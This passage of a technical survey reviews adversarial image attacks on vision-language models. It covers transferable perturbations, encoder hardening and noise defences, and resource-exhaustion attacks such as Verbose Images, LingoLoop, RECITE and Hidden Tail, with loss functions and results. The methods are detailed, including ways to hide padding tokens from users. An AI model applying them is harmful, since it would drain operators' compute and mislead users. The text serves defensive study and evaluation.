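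Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder and is high among CLIP-based models, but their results show high transfer in only one direction. Pictures crafted on the FARE version reduced the standard CLIP version's score to 45, while pictures crafted on the CLIP version barely affected FARE. This may be because defeating a hardened encoder requires larger changes to the features, which then also work on its weaker relative. If this guess is right, a published robust encoder is a good surrogate for attacking ordinary models.

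A feature attack therefore doesn't always transfer to a model with a related encoder, and it shouldn't be expected to transfer to a model with an unrelated one either. The images that Shi and colleagues altered to fool one guard model rarely fooled another, even though part of their loss was computed on the encoder's vectors.

### One perturbation for many pictures

An attacker who posts pictures online can't know which other pictures a model will process with them, or what the user will ask. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for this setting. It uses two perturbations computed on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, which accepts several images at once. The attacker adds them to any two pictures in a set. They are called universal perturbations because the attacker doesn't recompute them for each picture.

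Their objective combines five losses, all computed in the language model or on its output, with the model's weights frozen. One makes the correct tokens improbable:

$$L_{\text{lm}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1 - P(t_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i})\bigr)$$

Here $s_{1:i}$ is the input sequence up to token $i$, and $t_{i+1}$ is the correct next token. The attacker minimises this loss, which is large when the model gives the correct token a probability near one and close to zero once that token has become unlikely, so the search concentrates on tokens that the attack has not yet disturbed. Two further losses push the model's internal states and attention weights away from their values for clean pictures. The attention weights determine how much each token's internal state draws on every other token.

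A fourth loss is meant to spread the damage to pictures that the attacker never touched:

$$L_{\text{contagious}} = -\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in N_p} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

$A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$, where each layer has $H$ parallel heads. $C$ contains the clean tokens and $N_p$ the tokens of the perturbed pictures. Minimising the loss makes clean tokens attend more to perturbed ones. The last loss weakens the link between a picture and its number in the text, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the pictures.

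In these models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a perturbed picture at the end of a set can't affect how the model processes the pictures before it, though it can still affect the answer. This fits Ishmam and colleagues' finding that the attack worked best on the first two pictures and slightly less well on the last two. Two perturbations worked considerably better than one, but adding more made little further difference.

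With the two perturbations at 12/255, the attack success rate (the share of altered examples that lead to a wrong answer) averaged 75.8% across seven open models and five sets of multi-image questions. The best earlier attack in each setting averaged 56.3%. The new attack's rate was 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP, whose weights it used, and averaged 76.5% on the other six models.

Surprisingly, the attack works slightly better on unfamiliar models than on the one used to make it. Some of those models may be worse at questions about several pictures, and the stated definition of success leaves unclear whether it includes errors a model would have made anyway. On NLVR2, where the model has to say whether a statement about two photographs is true, the attack's average success rate was 59.7%, only about 10 points above the error rate from guessing. The contagious loss and the losses used with it help moderately.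 On one set of questions, the full method succeeded 73% of the time, and versions with only three of the five losses succeeded 67% to 69% of the time.

Even with these reservations, LAMP weakens the claim that losses computed in the language model transfer poorly. Ishmam and colleagues also tested an earlier method that optimises a perturbation against whole multimodal models. Its success rate fell from 44% on Mantis-CLIP to 16% on VILA-1.5, while LAMP's stayed near 70% on both. Transfer probably depends as much on the attacker's goal, which for LAMP is only to cause an error, as on where the attacker computes the loss.

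A universal perturbation that must also produce exact sentences faces a stricter limit. Li and colleagues consider two pictures that must produce different sentences and so need different vectors. They divide the distance between the two required sets of vectors by the distance between the pictures to get the expansion that the attack requires. Adding the same perturbation to both pictures doesn't change the difference between them, so all of the expansion has to come from the encoder. If the required expansion exceeds the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch any difference, no single perturbation can work. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so making them trigger different commands requires a very large expansion. Many different vectors can trigger the same sentence, however, which loosens the limit because the attacker can use whichever pair lies closest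 together. The success rate on Qwen also doesn't fall steadily as targets are added, since it was 61% with four targets and slightly higher with five.

### Hardening the vision encoder

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,T,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, T,\, y) \Bigr]$$

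The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$. Training a whole multimodal model this way takes a lot of compute, so developers have mostly hardened the encoder alone. FARE and Sim-CLIP, both from 2024, fine-tune CLIP on attacked images while keeping its vectors close to the original ones. A developer can then replace the standard encoder in an existing multimodal model with the hardened one.

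Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the encoder's vectors close to those of CLIP limits how robust it can become. They compared FARE and Sim-CLIP with encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start, without this restriction. AdvXLCLIP-L learned from a web-scale dataset of image-text pairs. AdvXL-G had similar training, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet labels, and the smaller ViT-B/16 had adversarial training on ImageNet only. Malik and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and trained the combined model in the standard way.

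Their strongest untargeted attack uses a budget of 8/255 and full access to the model. They first attack each picture using several correct answers as references, then set aside the pictures whose scores have already collapsed and attack the rest again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives average caption scores over two datasets and average accuracy over four sets of questions, with 500 pictures from each. The last column gives robust accuracy, the accuracy on pictures altered by this attack within the stated budget.

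| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Question accuracy, clean | Question accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
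| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L has nearly twice FARE's robust accuracy. On clean pictures, it scores 2.7 percentage points below standard CLIP, while FARE scores 6 points below. Malik and colleagues retrained both baselines to accept larger pictures, so the figures may differ from those in the original work. Even the best model in the table loses about two-fifths of its clean accuracy under attack.

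Testing with only a weak attack can also make a defence look much more robust than it is. At the same budget, FARE's robust accuracy was 25.9% under a single 100-round attack but 14.2% under the stronger procedure. These figures concern wrong answers, and separate tests are needed to find out whether hardened encoders also prevent overlong ones.

Malik and colleagues conclude that training on image-text pairs, rather than scale alone, makes robustness carry over to the full model. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image-text training, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet is smaller than AdvXLCLIP-L and saw far less data, and they tested no large encoder trained under attack on images alone. However, AdvXLCLIP-L did better than AdvXL-G, which suggests that further training on ImageNet labels does some harm.

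They also propose a way to predict which encoders will work before training a full model. They fit a linear map from the hardened encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then check whether the mapped vectors still identify objects in attacked pictures. The AdvXL encoders passed this test and the ImageNet-only encoders mostly failed, which is consistent with the later results in LLaVA.

### Evidence that the encoder is the weak point

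Several of these experiments indicate that attacks on the image succeed mainly by corrupting the encoder's vectors, even when the attacker computes the loss on the words. In one, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA two encoders, the robust AdvXL-G and standard CLIP. Under a single attack at 8/255, the caption score on the COCO dataset was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4 with CLIP alone and 10.9 with both. The language model still received the robust encoder's vectors, but it hadn't learned to rely on them when the other set was corrupted. Adding a robust encoder beside a fragile one therefore does little to defend the model.

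Adversarially training the later parts didn't make up for a fragile encoder either. When Malik and colleagues kept standard CLIP and trained LLaVA's connector and language model on attacked pictures, clean question accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack was still zero. The same training helped when the encoder was already robust (last row of the table). But when they updated the robust encoder as well, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They suggest that this further training damages the robust features the encoder had learned.

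An end-to-end attacker still uses the language model to find which change in the vectors will produce the desired words. Once the perturbation exists, however, it affects the model only through the vectors, so a defence that restores them should also restore the answer.

### Random noise as a defence

An operator can also try to disrupt a finely tuned perturbation by adding random noise to the image. Malik and colleagues did this just before LLaVA processed each image, without any retraining. With the standard CLIP encoder, the noise raised performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the hardened models and largely preserved performance on clean images.

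They explain the effect by measuring how similar an attacked picture's vectors are to those of its clean original, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For standard CLIP, adding noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise hardly changes the vectors of a clean picture, but those of an attacked picture are unstable, and noise moves them back towards the original. For their hardened model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, which left little room for improvement.

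Many defences based on random changes fail once the attacker plans for them, so the attacker's knowledge matters in this test. Malik and colleagues call the setting black-box, but their attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only the specific noise the operator will draw. They also tested an attacker who knows that the operator adds noise and uses expectation over transformation, with noisy copies of the picture that cover the operator's noise range. The defence still helped substantially against this attacker.

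That is a more serious test than most noise defences receive, but one failed search doesn't prove the defence secure. An attacker could average over more copies or run more rounds. Malik and colleagues state that the protection does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers with less knowledge.

A perturbation made to work on many pictures may also withstand noise better than one tuned to a single picture. Ishmam and colleagues tested LAMP on Mantis-CLIP with a defence that adds random noise to incoming pictures, and the attack still succeeded 70% of the time, close to its rate without the defence. But other researchers designed that defence to confuse attackers who search by sending many queries, and LAMP sends the target none, so the test doesn't show how well LAMP would work against noise chosen to stop it.

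Changing the prompt as a defense takes even fewer resources. Earlier work reported that a model becomes more robust if the operator warns it that the picture may be altered, or puts a random string before the question. Malik and colleagues repeated those tests with their stronger attack and found only marginal gains for LLaVA with standard CLIP. The gains were somewhat larger when the model already had a robust encoder.

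## Attacks that make the answer longer, with full access to the model

If a model stopped with the same probability $p$ at every step, its answers would average $1/p$ tokens, as explained earlier. An operator's token limit $L$ reduces this average to

$$\bar{n} = \frac{1-(1-p)^L}{p}$$

At $p = 0.02$, a limit of 512 tokens barely changes the average answer length of 50 tokens. At $p = 0.002$, it lowers the average from 500 tokens to about 321, and about 36% of answers reach the limit. Lowering $p$ by another factor of ten would raise the average only to about 487, because most answers would reach the limit. Any reported multiple for the increase in answer length therefore depends partly on the operator's limit.

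In a slightly more realistic example, every sentence has ten tokens, and the model can stop only after a full stop, which it does half the time. Its answers average two sentences, or 20 tokens. An attacker who lowers the probability of stopping there from 50% to 5% raises the average to 200 tokens without changing anything at the other positions. This is hard to do with a small change to the picture, because each token also depends on the text before it, and a finished caption makes stopping much more likely. The attacks below differ mainly in how they keep the model writing past that point. All of them require gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights.

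### Lowering the chance of stopping

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. They searched for inputs that produce large activations (the intermediate values a network computes) in all layers. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an input that activates more of the network leaves fewer multiplications to skip. The computation then uses more energy without necessarily producing a longer answer.

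In 2022, Simin Chen and colleagues designed NICGSlowDown to make captions longer. They attacked small captioning models, in which one network processes the picture and a recurrent network writes the caption. They altered the picture to lower the scores of the end-of-sequence token and of the tokens the model would otherwise have written.

This method is harder to use on larger multimodal models, which often draw each token at random. The same picture can then produce a different caption each time, so the attacker has no fixed list of tokens to make less likely. Gao and colleagues designed Verbose Images for this situation. They measured energy use and response time in four models and found that both rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, so they made length their goal. Their first loss, shown earlier, is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token over all positions.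 The other two losses, also mentioned earlier, change the caption from what the model would usually write without targeting any particular token.

They define the uncertainty loss as

$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_i,\, \mathcal{U}\bigr)$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary at position $i$, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. As the attacker reduces this loss, the model samples previously unlikely words more often.

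For the variety of the model's internal states, they use

$$L_{\text{diversity}} = -\bigl\| [g_1;\, g_2;\, \dots;\, g_N] \bigr\|_*$$

Each $g_i$ is the hidden state for one generated token, a vector that the model computes inside its layers. Stacked together, these vectors form a matrix whose rank is the number of independent directions among them. The rank is low when the model keeps returning to similar states. Rank is too hard to optimise directly, so Gao and colleagues substitute the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

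The attack then rescales the three losses to similar sizes and changes their weights as the search proceeds. With the published constants, the formula for the uncertainty loss's weight divides by zero, so the formulas alone aren't enough to reproduce the attack.

### How much longer the captions became

Gao and colleagues tested four open models on 1,000 pictures each from ImageNet and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. BLIP had 224 million parameters. BLIP-2 contained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 each contained one with 7 billion. The attack ran for 1,000 rounds per picture with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and answers could have at most 512 tokens. The researchers also adapted both older attacks to these models. The table gives the average number of tokens per caption on MS-COCO.

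| Model | Original picture | Sponge example | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 66 | 179 | 319 | 31.8 times |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 23 | 104 | 227 | 25.7 times |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 93 | 94 | 140 | 2.2 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 220 | 233 | 321 | 7.1 times |

Random noise within the same budget left the lengths almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues report overall increases of 7.87 times on MS-COCO and 8.56 times on ImageNet. These figures match the total caption length across the four models divided by the total for the original pictures, and no single model's increase is very close to both. BLIP and BLIP-2 have the largest multiples mainly because their normal captions are so short. InstructBLIP, which normally writes the longest captions, added only 77 tokens. Across all four models, verbose images produced captions about 65% longer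 than NICGSlowDown did, so the older attack worked better on these models than its design for small captioning models would suggest.

The averages also don't show that most attacked pictures produced either a very long answer or a short one. On BLIP and BLIP-2, a short answer mostly meant the attack had failed. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 sometimes replied that they couldn't describe the image, which is a failure, but not the one the attacker wanted, and it uses very little of the operator's compute.

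BLIP-2's captions became 26 times longer, while its response time and energy use each rose about 20-fold, from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds and from 16 to 322 joules. Processing the picture takes the same amount of work regardless of caption length, so time and energy rose less than length did.

Making a verbose image also takes a lot of time and energy. For BLIP-2, the 1,000 rounds took 442 seconds and about 67,000 joules. Processing the finished image used about 304 joules more than processing a clean one, so the victim would have to process it more than 220 times before the extra energy exceeded what the attacker had used. After only 100 rounds, the captions averaged 70 tokens, and the victim's extra energy use would match the attacker's after about 55 uses. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker send many copies of the same image.

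The extra text was usually wrong. On MS-COCO, between 11% and 24% of the objects mentioned in normal captions were absent from the picture, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 80% for verbose images. Some of this increase may come from the measurement, because Gao and colleagues used another model to list the objects in each picture, and a longer caption has more chances to mention something missing from that list. Still, the examples leave little doubt that errors increased. BLIP's caption for a picture of a cat watching television mentioned bears, pizzas, laptops and painted trucks. In an accuracy test, this would count as a successful perception attack, although Gao and colleagues never optimised for errors.

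In their ablation, they removed losses one at a time and in pairs. Surprisingly, on BLIP-2, the end-of-sequence loss alone produced captions of 119 tokens, fewer than the 140 from the uncertainty loss alone. The uncertainty and diversity losses together reached 177, although neither directly targets stopping, and all three reached 227. The uncertainty loss probably works so well because it also discourages stopping. The end-of-sequence token might have a probability of 90% at the end of a normal caption, but it would have only 0.002% in a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, so any movement towards uniformity lowers that probability sharply.

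Later in 2024, the same group extended the method from pictures to video under the name verbose samples.

### Where models stop

Verbose Images gives every position in the answer the same weight, although a model is far more likely to stop at some positions than at others. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *LingoLoop Attack*. They passed 5,000 pictures from each of the same two datasets through a model, labeled every token of its answers by part of speech, and recorded the probability that the end-of-sequence token would come next. In all four models they examined, this probability was much higher after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs.

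They used these averages as weights:

$$L_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, P(\text{end} \mid y_{<i},\, x+\delta,\, T)$$

The weight $w_i$ is proportional to the average probability of stopping after the kind of word just before position $i$. A position therefore gets a large weight after a full stop and a small one after the word "sandy".

Their second loss shrinks the model's hidden states in order to trap it in a loop:

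$$L_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bigl\| h_k^{(l)} \bigr\|_2$$

Here $h_k^{(l)}$ is the hidden state for generated token $k$ in layer $l$ of $L$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the loss. Fu and colleagues got the idea for this loss from an experiment with batches of 20 pictures. As they replaced clean pictures with ones that caused loops, the average size and spread of the hidden states fell, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. The experiment shows only that small hidden states and loops occur together.

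The ablation provides better evidence because the states were shrunk deliberately. It used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 100 MS-COCO images, 300 rounds of search, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| What the attacker optimises | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original pictures) | 68 |
| Verbose Images, all three losses | 328 |
| Smaller hidden states only | 562 |
| End-of-sequence probability, equal weights | 844 |
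| End-of-sequence probability, weighted by part of speech | 927 |
| Weighted probability and smaller hidden states | 964 |
| The same, with momentum in the search | 1,024 |

The part-of-speech weights added about 10% to the length. Fu and colleagues argue that equal weights waste effort on positions where the model was unlikely to stop. But a search with equal weights already concentrates on positions where stopping is likely, because the gradient of a token's probability $f$ with respect to its own score is $f(1-f)$. This is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.001 when it is 0.1%.

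The table shows a larger gap between equal weighting and Verbose Images. Weighting the end-of-sequence probability equally is the same as using only the first loss of Verbose Images, and it produced answers more than twice as long as the complete method did. On BLIP-2, however, Gao and colleagues found that adding the other two losses nearly doubled the length. Those losses may shorten answers on Qwen2.5-VL, or they may need more than 300 rounds to help, since Gao and colleagues used 1,000. In either case, most of LingoLoop's advantage over Verbose Images in this comparison doesn't come from its linguistic weights.

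The weights seem to reflect something that many models share. When Fu and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-3B with weights measured on three other models, the weighted loss alone produced between 901 and 921 tokens. Weights measured on English captions also lengthened answers to Chinese questions, from an average of 777 tokens with equal weights to 962. In both languages, a full stop marks a point where the answer is likely to end.

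On the full test of 200 MS-COCO pictures, LingoLoop pushed two models almost to the limit of 1,024 tokens, with averages of 1,002 for InstructBLIP and 1,020 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Outputs averaged 798 tokens on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 554 on InternVL3-8B. These are nine-fold and seven-fold increases, but they don't support the general claim that the attack consistently drives models to their limits. The abstract's most striking figure, a 367-fold increase, comes from raising the token limit to about 32,000.

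### Two ways to start a loop

Verbose Images (Gao and colleagues) made the model's hidden states more varied, while LingoLoop (Fu and colleagues) made them smaller and more alike, yet both produced longer answers. These results are compatible if a model normally stops because its text follows a familiar pattern to a familiar ending. An attacker could then delay the ending by moving the text away from that pattern or by making it repeat itself. The two papers' ablations used different models and token limits, so we can't tell from them which method works better.

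An attacker can also start a repetition loop by making the model output the first few repetitions. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an attack called RECITE, first posted as RECALLED. The attack takes the model's normal answer up to its first punctuation mark and builds a target from it. The word-level version repeats the last word five times, so the target for the dog photograph would be "A dog runs on the beach beach beach beach beach beach". The sentence-level version repeats the whole opening. The attack then adjusts the picture to make the target likely, using the same objective as the targeted-text attack shown earlier.

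That objective has no term for the end-of-sequence token or for anything after the fifth repetition. The attack relies on language models' tendency to continue patterns in their own text. Once the model has written "beach" six times, a seventh is likely, and each further repetition strengthens the pattern.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with up to 1,000 rounds of search and cut answers off at 500 tokens, so a success in effect means the model was still repeating itself at that point. The word-level version succeeded in 94% of cases on average across seven models from three families. The sentence-level version succeeded much less often, from 16% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA to 72% on the smaller of two InstructBLIP models. A longer target requires more correct tokens, and one wrong token early on may break the pattern.

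The reported average lengths are above 1,900 tokens, about 26 times the normal length. These averages fit the success rates only if they exclude most of the failures. On the larger LLaVA, sentence-level pictures averaged 1,427 tokens. If 16% had produced 2,048 tokens and the rest a normal answer of 34, the average would have been about 356. An attacker who sends untested pictures should therefore expect a smaller increase than reported, although anyone with the model's weights can check each picture before using it.

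Under attack, LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version took 55 times as long as usual to respond, the smallest Qwen model 31 times, and InstructBLIP 6 times. The increase of "over 54×" that Gao, Zhang and colleagues mention applies only to LLaVA.

Searching over pixels instead of tokens saves an attacker time. RECITE took between 15 and 61 seconds, while a text attack that searches for a string of tokens to make a language model produce a repeated target took between 29 and 105 minutes, depending on the model. A filter that looks for strange prompts also won't detect RECITE, since the user's question is ordinary text.

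### Hiding the extra tokens

A person who asks for a caption and receives the word "beach" two thousand times will notice that something is wrong. This is a problem for an attacker who posts pictures online and relies on other people to submit them, rather than submitting them directly, because those people may report the faulty answer or stop using the picture. This attacker also doesn't know what question will accompany the picture, as with the attacks on guard models.

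Changing the question weakens LingoLoop considerably. The pictures Fu and colleagues made for the question "What is shown in this image?" drove Qwen2.5-VL-3B to a limit of 2,048 tokens. With four rewordings of that question, the average answer fell to between 550 and 611 tokens, still four to eight times the normal length. The same pictures also lengthened answers to general-knowledge questions. The model normally used 18 tokens to name the largest ocean, but wrote 158 with an attacked picture. In one case, it gave the right name and then continued with facts about the Pacific.

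Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Tail*, designed an attack for pictures that people the attacker doesn't know will give to a model. The model first gives a normal answer, then writes a long run of special tokens, which are markers that organise a conversation inside the model, such as the one that opens a new message. Software usually removes these tokens before displaying an answer, so the user sees a correct reply and a delay that looks like a slow connection.

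For each picture, they asked GPT-4o to write 60 different questions and used 40 of them in the search. They recorded the target model's normal answer $r$ to each, with $K$ tokens, and combined three losses:

$$L = \frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}(z_i, r_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{i=K+1}^{K+M} \mathrm{CE}(z_i, s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_3}{K+M}\sum_{i=1}^{K+M} z_i^{\text{end}}$$

$z_i$ contains the model's scores for all tokens at position $i$, and CE is again cross-entropy. The first term keeps the normal answer in place. The second makes the model write the special token $s$ at each of the next $M = 1{,}024$ positions. The third lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token throughout. It uses the score instead of the probability, so its gradient doesn't shrink when the probability is small. The search picks a different question in each round and gives more weight to whichever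 term is improving most slowly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B and Google's Gemma3-4B. They used ten pictures from MS-COCO with the 20 remaining questions for each, and limited answers to 2,048 tokens. They also ran Verbose Images on the same pictures, using the same set of questions in its search. Attack success rate here is the share of answers that reach the token limit. GPT-4.1-mini scored the visible text for correctness, clarity and quality, and the last column gives the average on a scale of 1 to 5.

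| Model | Picture | Attack success rate | Tokens generated | Tokens visible | Quality of visible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 0% | 80 | 79 | 4.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Verbose Images | 15% | 475 | 474 | 4.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hidden Tail | 72% | 1,543 | 160 | 4.75 |
| MiMo-VL | Original | 3% | 324 | 323 | 4.67 |
| MiMo-VL | Verbose Images | 52% | 1,224 | 1,220 | 2.34 |
| MiMo-VL | Hidden Tail | 84% | 1,831 | 468 | 4.29 |
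| Gemma3 | Original | 0% | 212 | 211 | 4.09 |
| Gemma3 | Verbose Images | 45% | 1,079 | 1,043 | 1.59 |
| Gemma3 | Hidden Tail | 68% | 1,495 | 298 | 3.68 |

Hidden Tail made every model generate more tokens than Verbose Images did, and it damaged the visible text far less. VLMInferSlow, an attack that works without gradients, at most roughly doubled the length in the same test. On Qwen2.5-VL, Hidden Tail raised the average response time from 2.7 to 49 seconds. The multiple for that model (19) is much larger than those for MiMo-VL (5.7) and Gemma3 (7.1), partly because Qwen2.5-VL gives the shortest normal answers. MiMo-VL writes out its reasoning first, so its normal output is already closer to the length limit.

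The disguise is imperfect, since the visible answers were 40% to 100% longer than normal, and on Gemma3 the correctness score fell from 3.49 to 3.03. The sample is also small. Each success rate is based on 200 answers from only ten pictures, so one picture that resists the attack could lower the rate by up to ten percentage points.

The attack works with several special tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried seven on Qwen2.5-VL and reached the limit in 70% to 89% of cases, so blocking only one would achieve little. An operator could instead prevent the model from writing any special token that has no use inside an answer, or end the answer after several in a row. These rules would catch this attack more easily than one that pads the answer with ordinary words, because special tokens are easy to recognise even though the user never sees them.

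### How large a change the attack needs

Zhang and colleagues obtained these results with a perturbation budget of 64/255, eight times the usual value. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack became much weaker with smaller budgets.

| Perturbation budget | Attack success rate | Tokens generated | Tokens visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 164 | 163 |
| 16/255 | 29% | 748 | 307 |
| 32/255 | 44% | 1,008 | 160 |
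| 64/255 | 72% | 1,543 | 160 |

At 8/255, no answer reached the limit. The answers were twice as long as normal, but nearly all of the extra tokens were visible, so the tail had not formed. Malik and colleagues needed only 8/255 to reduce LLaVA's accuracy on questions to zero when it used a standard encoder, and 4/255 to make it write exact sentences almost every time. A length attack therefore appears to need a much larger change to the picture than an attack on accuracy.

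The numbers use different units, however, because Zhang and colleagues apply the budget after the model's image processor has rescaled the colour values. Many processors subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation, which for the widely used CLIP settings is about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 64/255 after processing then corresponds to about 17 levels in the original picture, and a change of 8/255 to only about 2. The failure at 8/255 would then be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the usual 8 levels per pixel. Zhang and colleagues convert the altered values back into a picture and describe the changes as inconspicuous even at the largest budget, but they support this with example pictures, not pixel measurements.

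Other length attacks work within small budgets. Verbose Images raised BLIP-2's captions from 9 tokens to 92 with a budget of 2/255, and to 141 with 4/255. LingoLoop averaged 991 of a possible 1,024 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 4/255. Making an answer longer is therefore not especially hard in itself. Hidden Tail attempts something harder, because a single perturbation has to preserve a correct answer, start a loop of unusual tokens and work for questions the attacker has never seen. In the same test, Verbose Images also had to work on unseen questions, and even at 64/255 it brought only 15% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers to the limit. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the variety of questions.

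The success criteria differ as well. An accuracy attack succeeds with any wrong answer, but Hidden Tail succeeds only if the answer reaches 2,048 tokens, so an answer that grows from 80 tokens to 1,900 counts as a failure. Researchers would have to run both kinds of attack on the same model, with the same pictures and questions and a budget measured in the original pixels, to find out which needs the larger change. Zhang and colleagues compare Hidden Tail only with other length attacks.

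## Length attacks with limited access, on video and on reasoning models

Companies that sell access to a model often keep its weights private, which rules out the gradient searches described so far. Researchers have still lengthened models' answers using gradients from the vision encoder alone, token probabilities returned by the model, or only the length of the finished answer.

### Gradients from the vision encoder alone

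Luo and Yuan call their attack, Verbose-Text Induction, gray-box. The attacker knows the model's structure and has the weights of the vision encoder and the connector, but not those of the language model.

To find the text prompt whose vectors the altered picture should imitate, Luo and Yuan have a small language model, GPT-2 XL, write candidates and train it by reinforcement learning, with the number of tokens in the target's answer as the reward. To test a candidate, they take its first few tokens and repeat them until they fill every place that a visual token would occupy, such as the 32 places in InstructBLIP. Let $t_i$ be the text vector in place $i$, $v_i$ the visual token that the altered picture produces there, and $c_i$ the cosine similarity of the two. The image search then solves

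$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\bar{c} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity over all $m$ places. The second term, the standard deviation, keeps the search from matching some places well and neglecting others.

The attacker needs more access to the language model than the stated assumptions suggest. The vectors $t_i$ normally come from the language model's own embedding table, which holds one vector for each text token. The prompt search also requires running the language model with text vectors in place of the picture, which a public service would not normally allow.

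With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the attack made BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL reach the limit on all 100 test pictures, and made InstructBLIP exceed 1,000 tokens on 99. Random noise left the lengths almost unchanged. Luo and Yuan report a 122-fold increase for BLIP-2 and a 6.5-fold increase for Qwen2-VL. The attack worked equally well on both, and the increases differ because BLIP-2 normally writes 8 tokens and Qwen2-VL writes 158.

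Verbose Images, which uses the whole model's gradients, produced outputs averaging between 519 and 1,004 tokens in the same test. The highest average was on InstructBLIP, where Gao and colleagues' original experiments averaged 140 tokens. Luo and Yuan ran the attack for five times as many rounds, doubled the token limit and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The strength of a length attack depends heavily on how researchers run it, so comparisons between papers are unreliable.

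### Token probabilities from queries

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, assume an attacker who can send pictures to a service and receive the answer and its token probabilities. The attacker gives each answer a score $S$, which rises when the answer is longer, the end-of-sequence token is less likely, and the model's probabilities are more evenly spread. In the end-of-sequence term, each position counts a tenth as much as the next, so nearly all the weight falls on the last position.

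To estimate a gradient, the attacker adds faint random noise patterns $\mu_i$ to the picture, each paired with its exact opposite, and compares the scores:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\eta q}\sum_{i=1}^{2q} \mu_i\, S(\delta + \eta\mu_i)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. If a pattern scores higher than its opposite, the estimate moves towards that pattern. Each round takes $2q$ queries and the attack runs for 500 rounds, so altering one picture with $q = 10$ would take 10,000 queries.

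Wang and colleagues argue that most large commercial providers offer the access they assume. However, their score uses the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position, as well as the 100 highest probabilities. A service that reveals probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would not provide enough information for the attack as designed.

They tested four captioning models: Flamingo, BLIP, GIT and Florence. On MS-COCO images, answers became 52% to 128% longer, averaging 82%. They report an average of 77% on ImageNet, although their four results average 80%. They also submitted images that the older full-access attacks had produced on other models, unchanged. These changed the length by between −9% and +18%, so the older attacks transferred poorly.

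Some of the added length may come from general damage to the picture. Ordinary JPEG compression lengthened BLIP's answers by 29% on MS-COCO and 36% on ImageNet, compared with 72% and 74% for the attack. But the compression changed the pictures far more than the attack did, so this comparison probably overstates the role of general damage.

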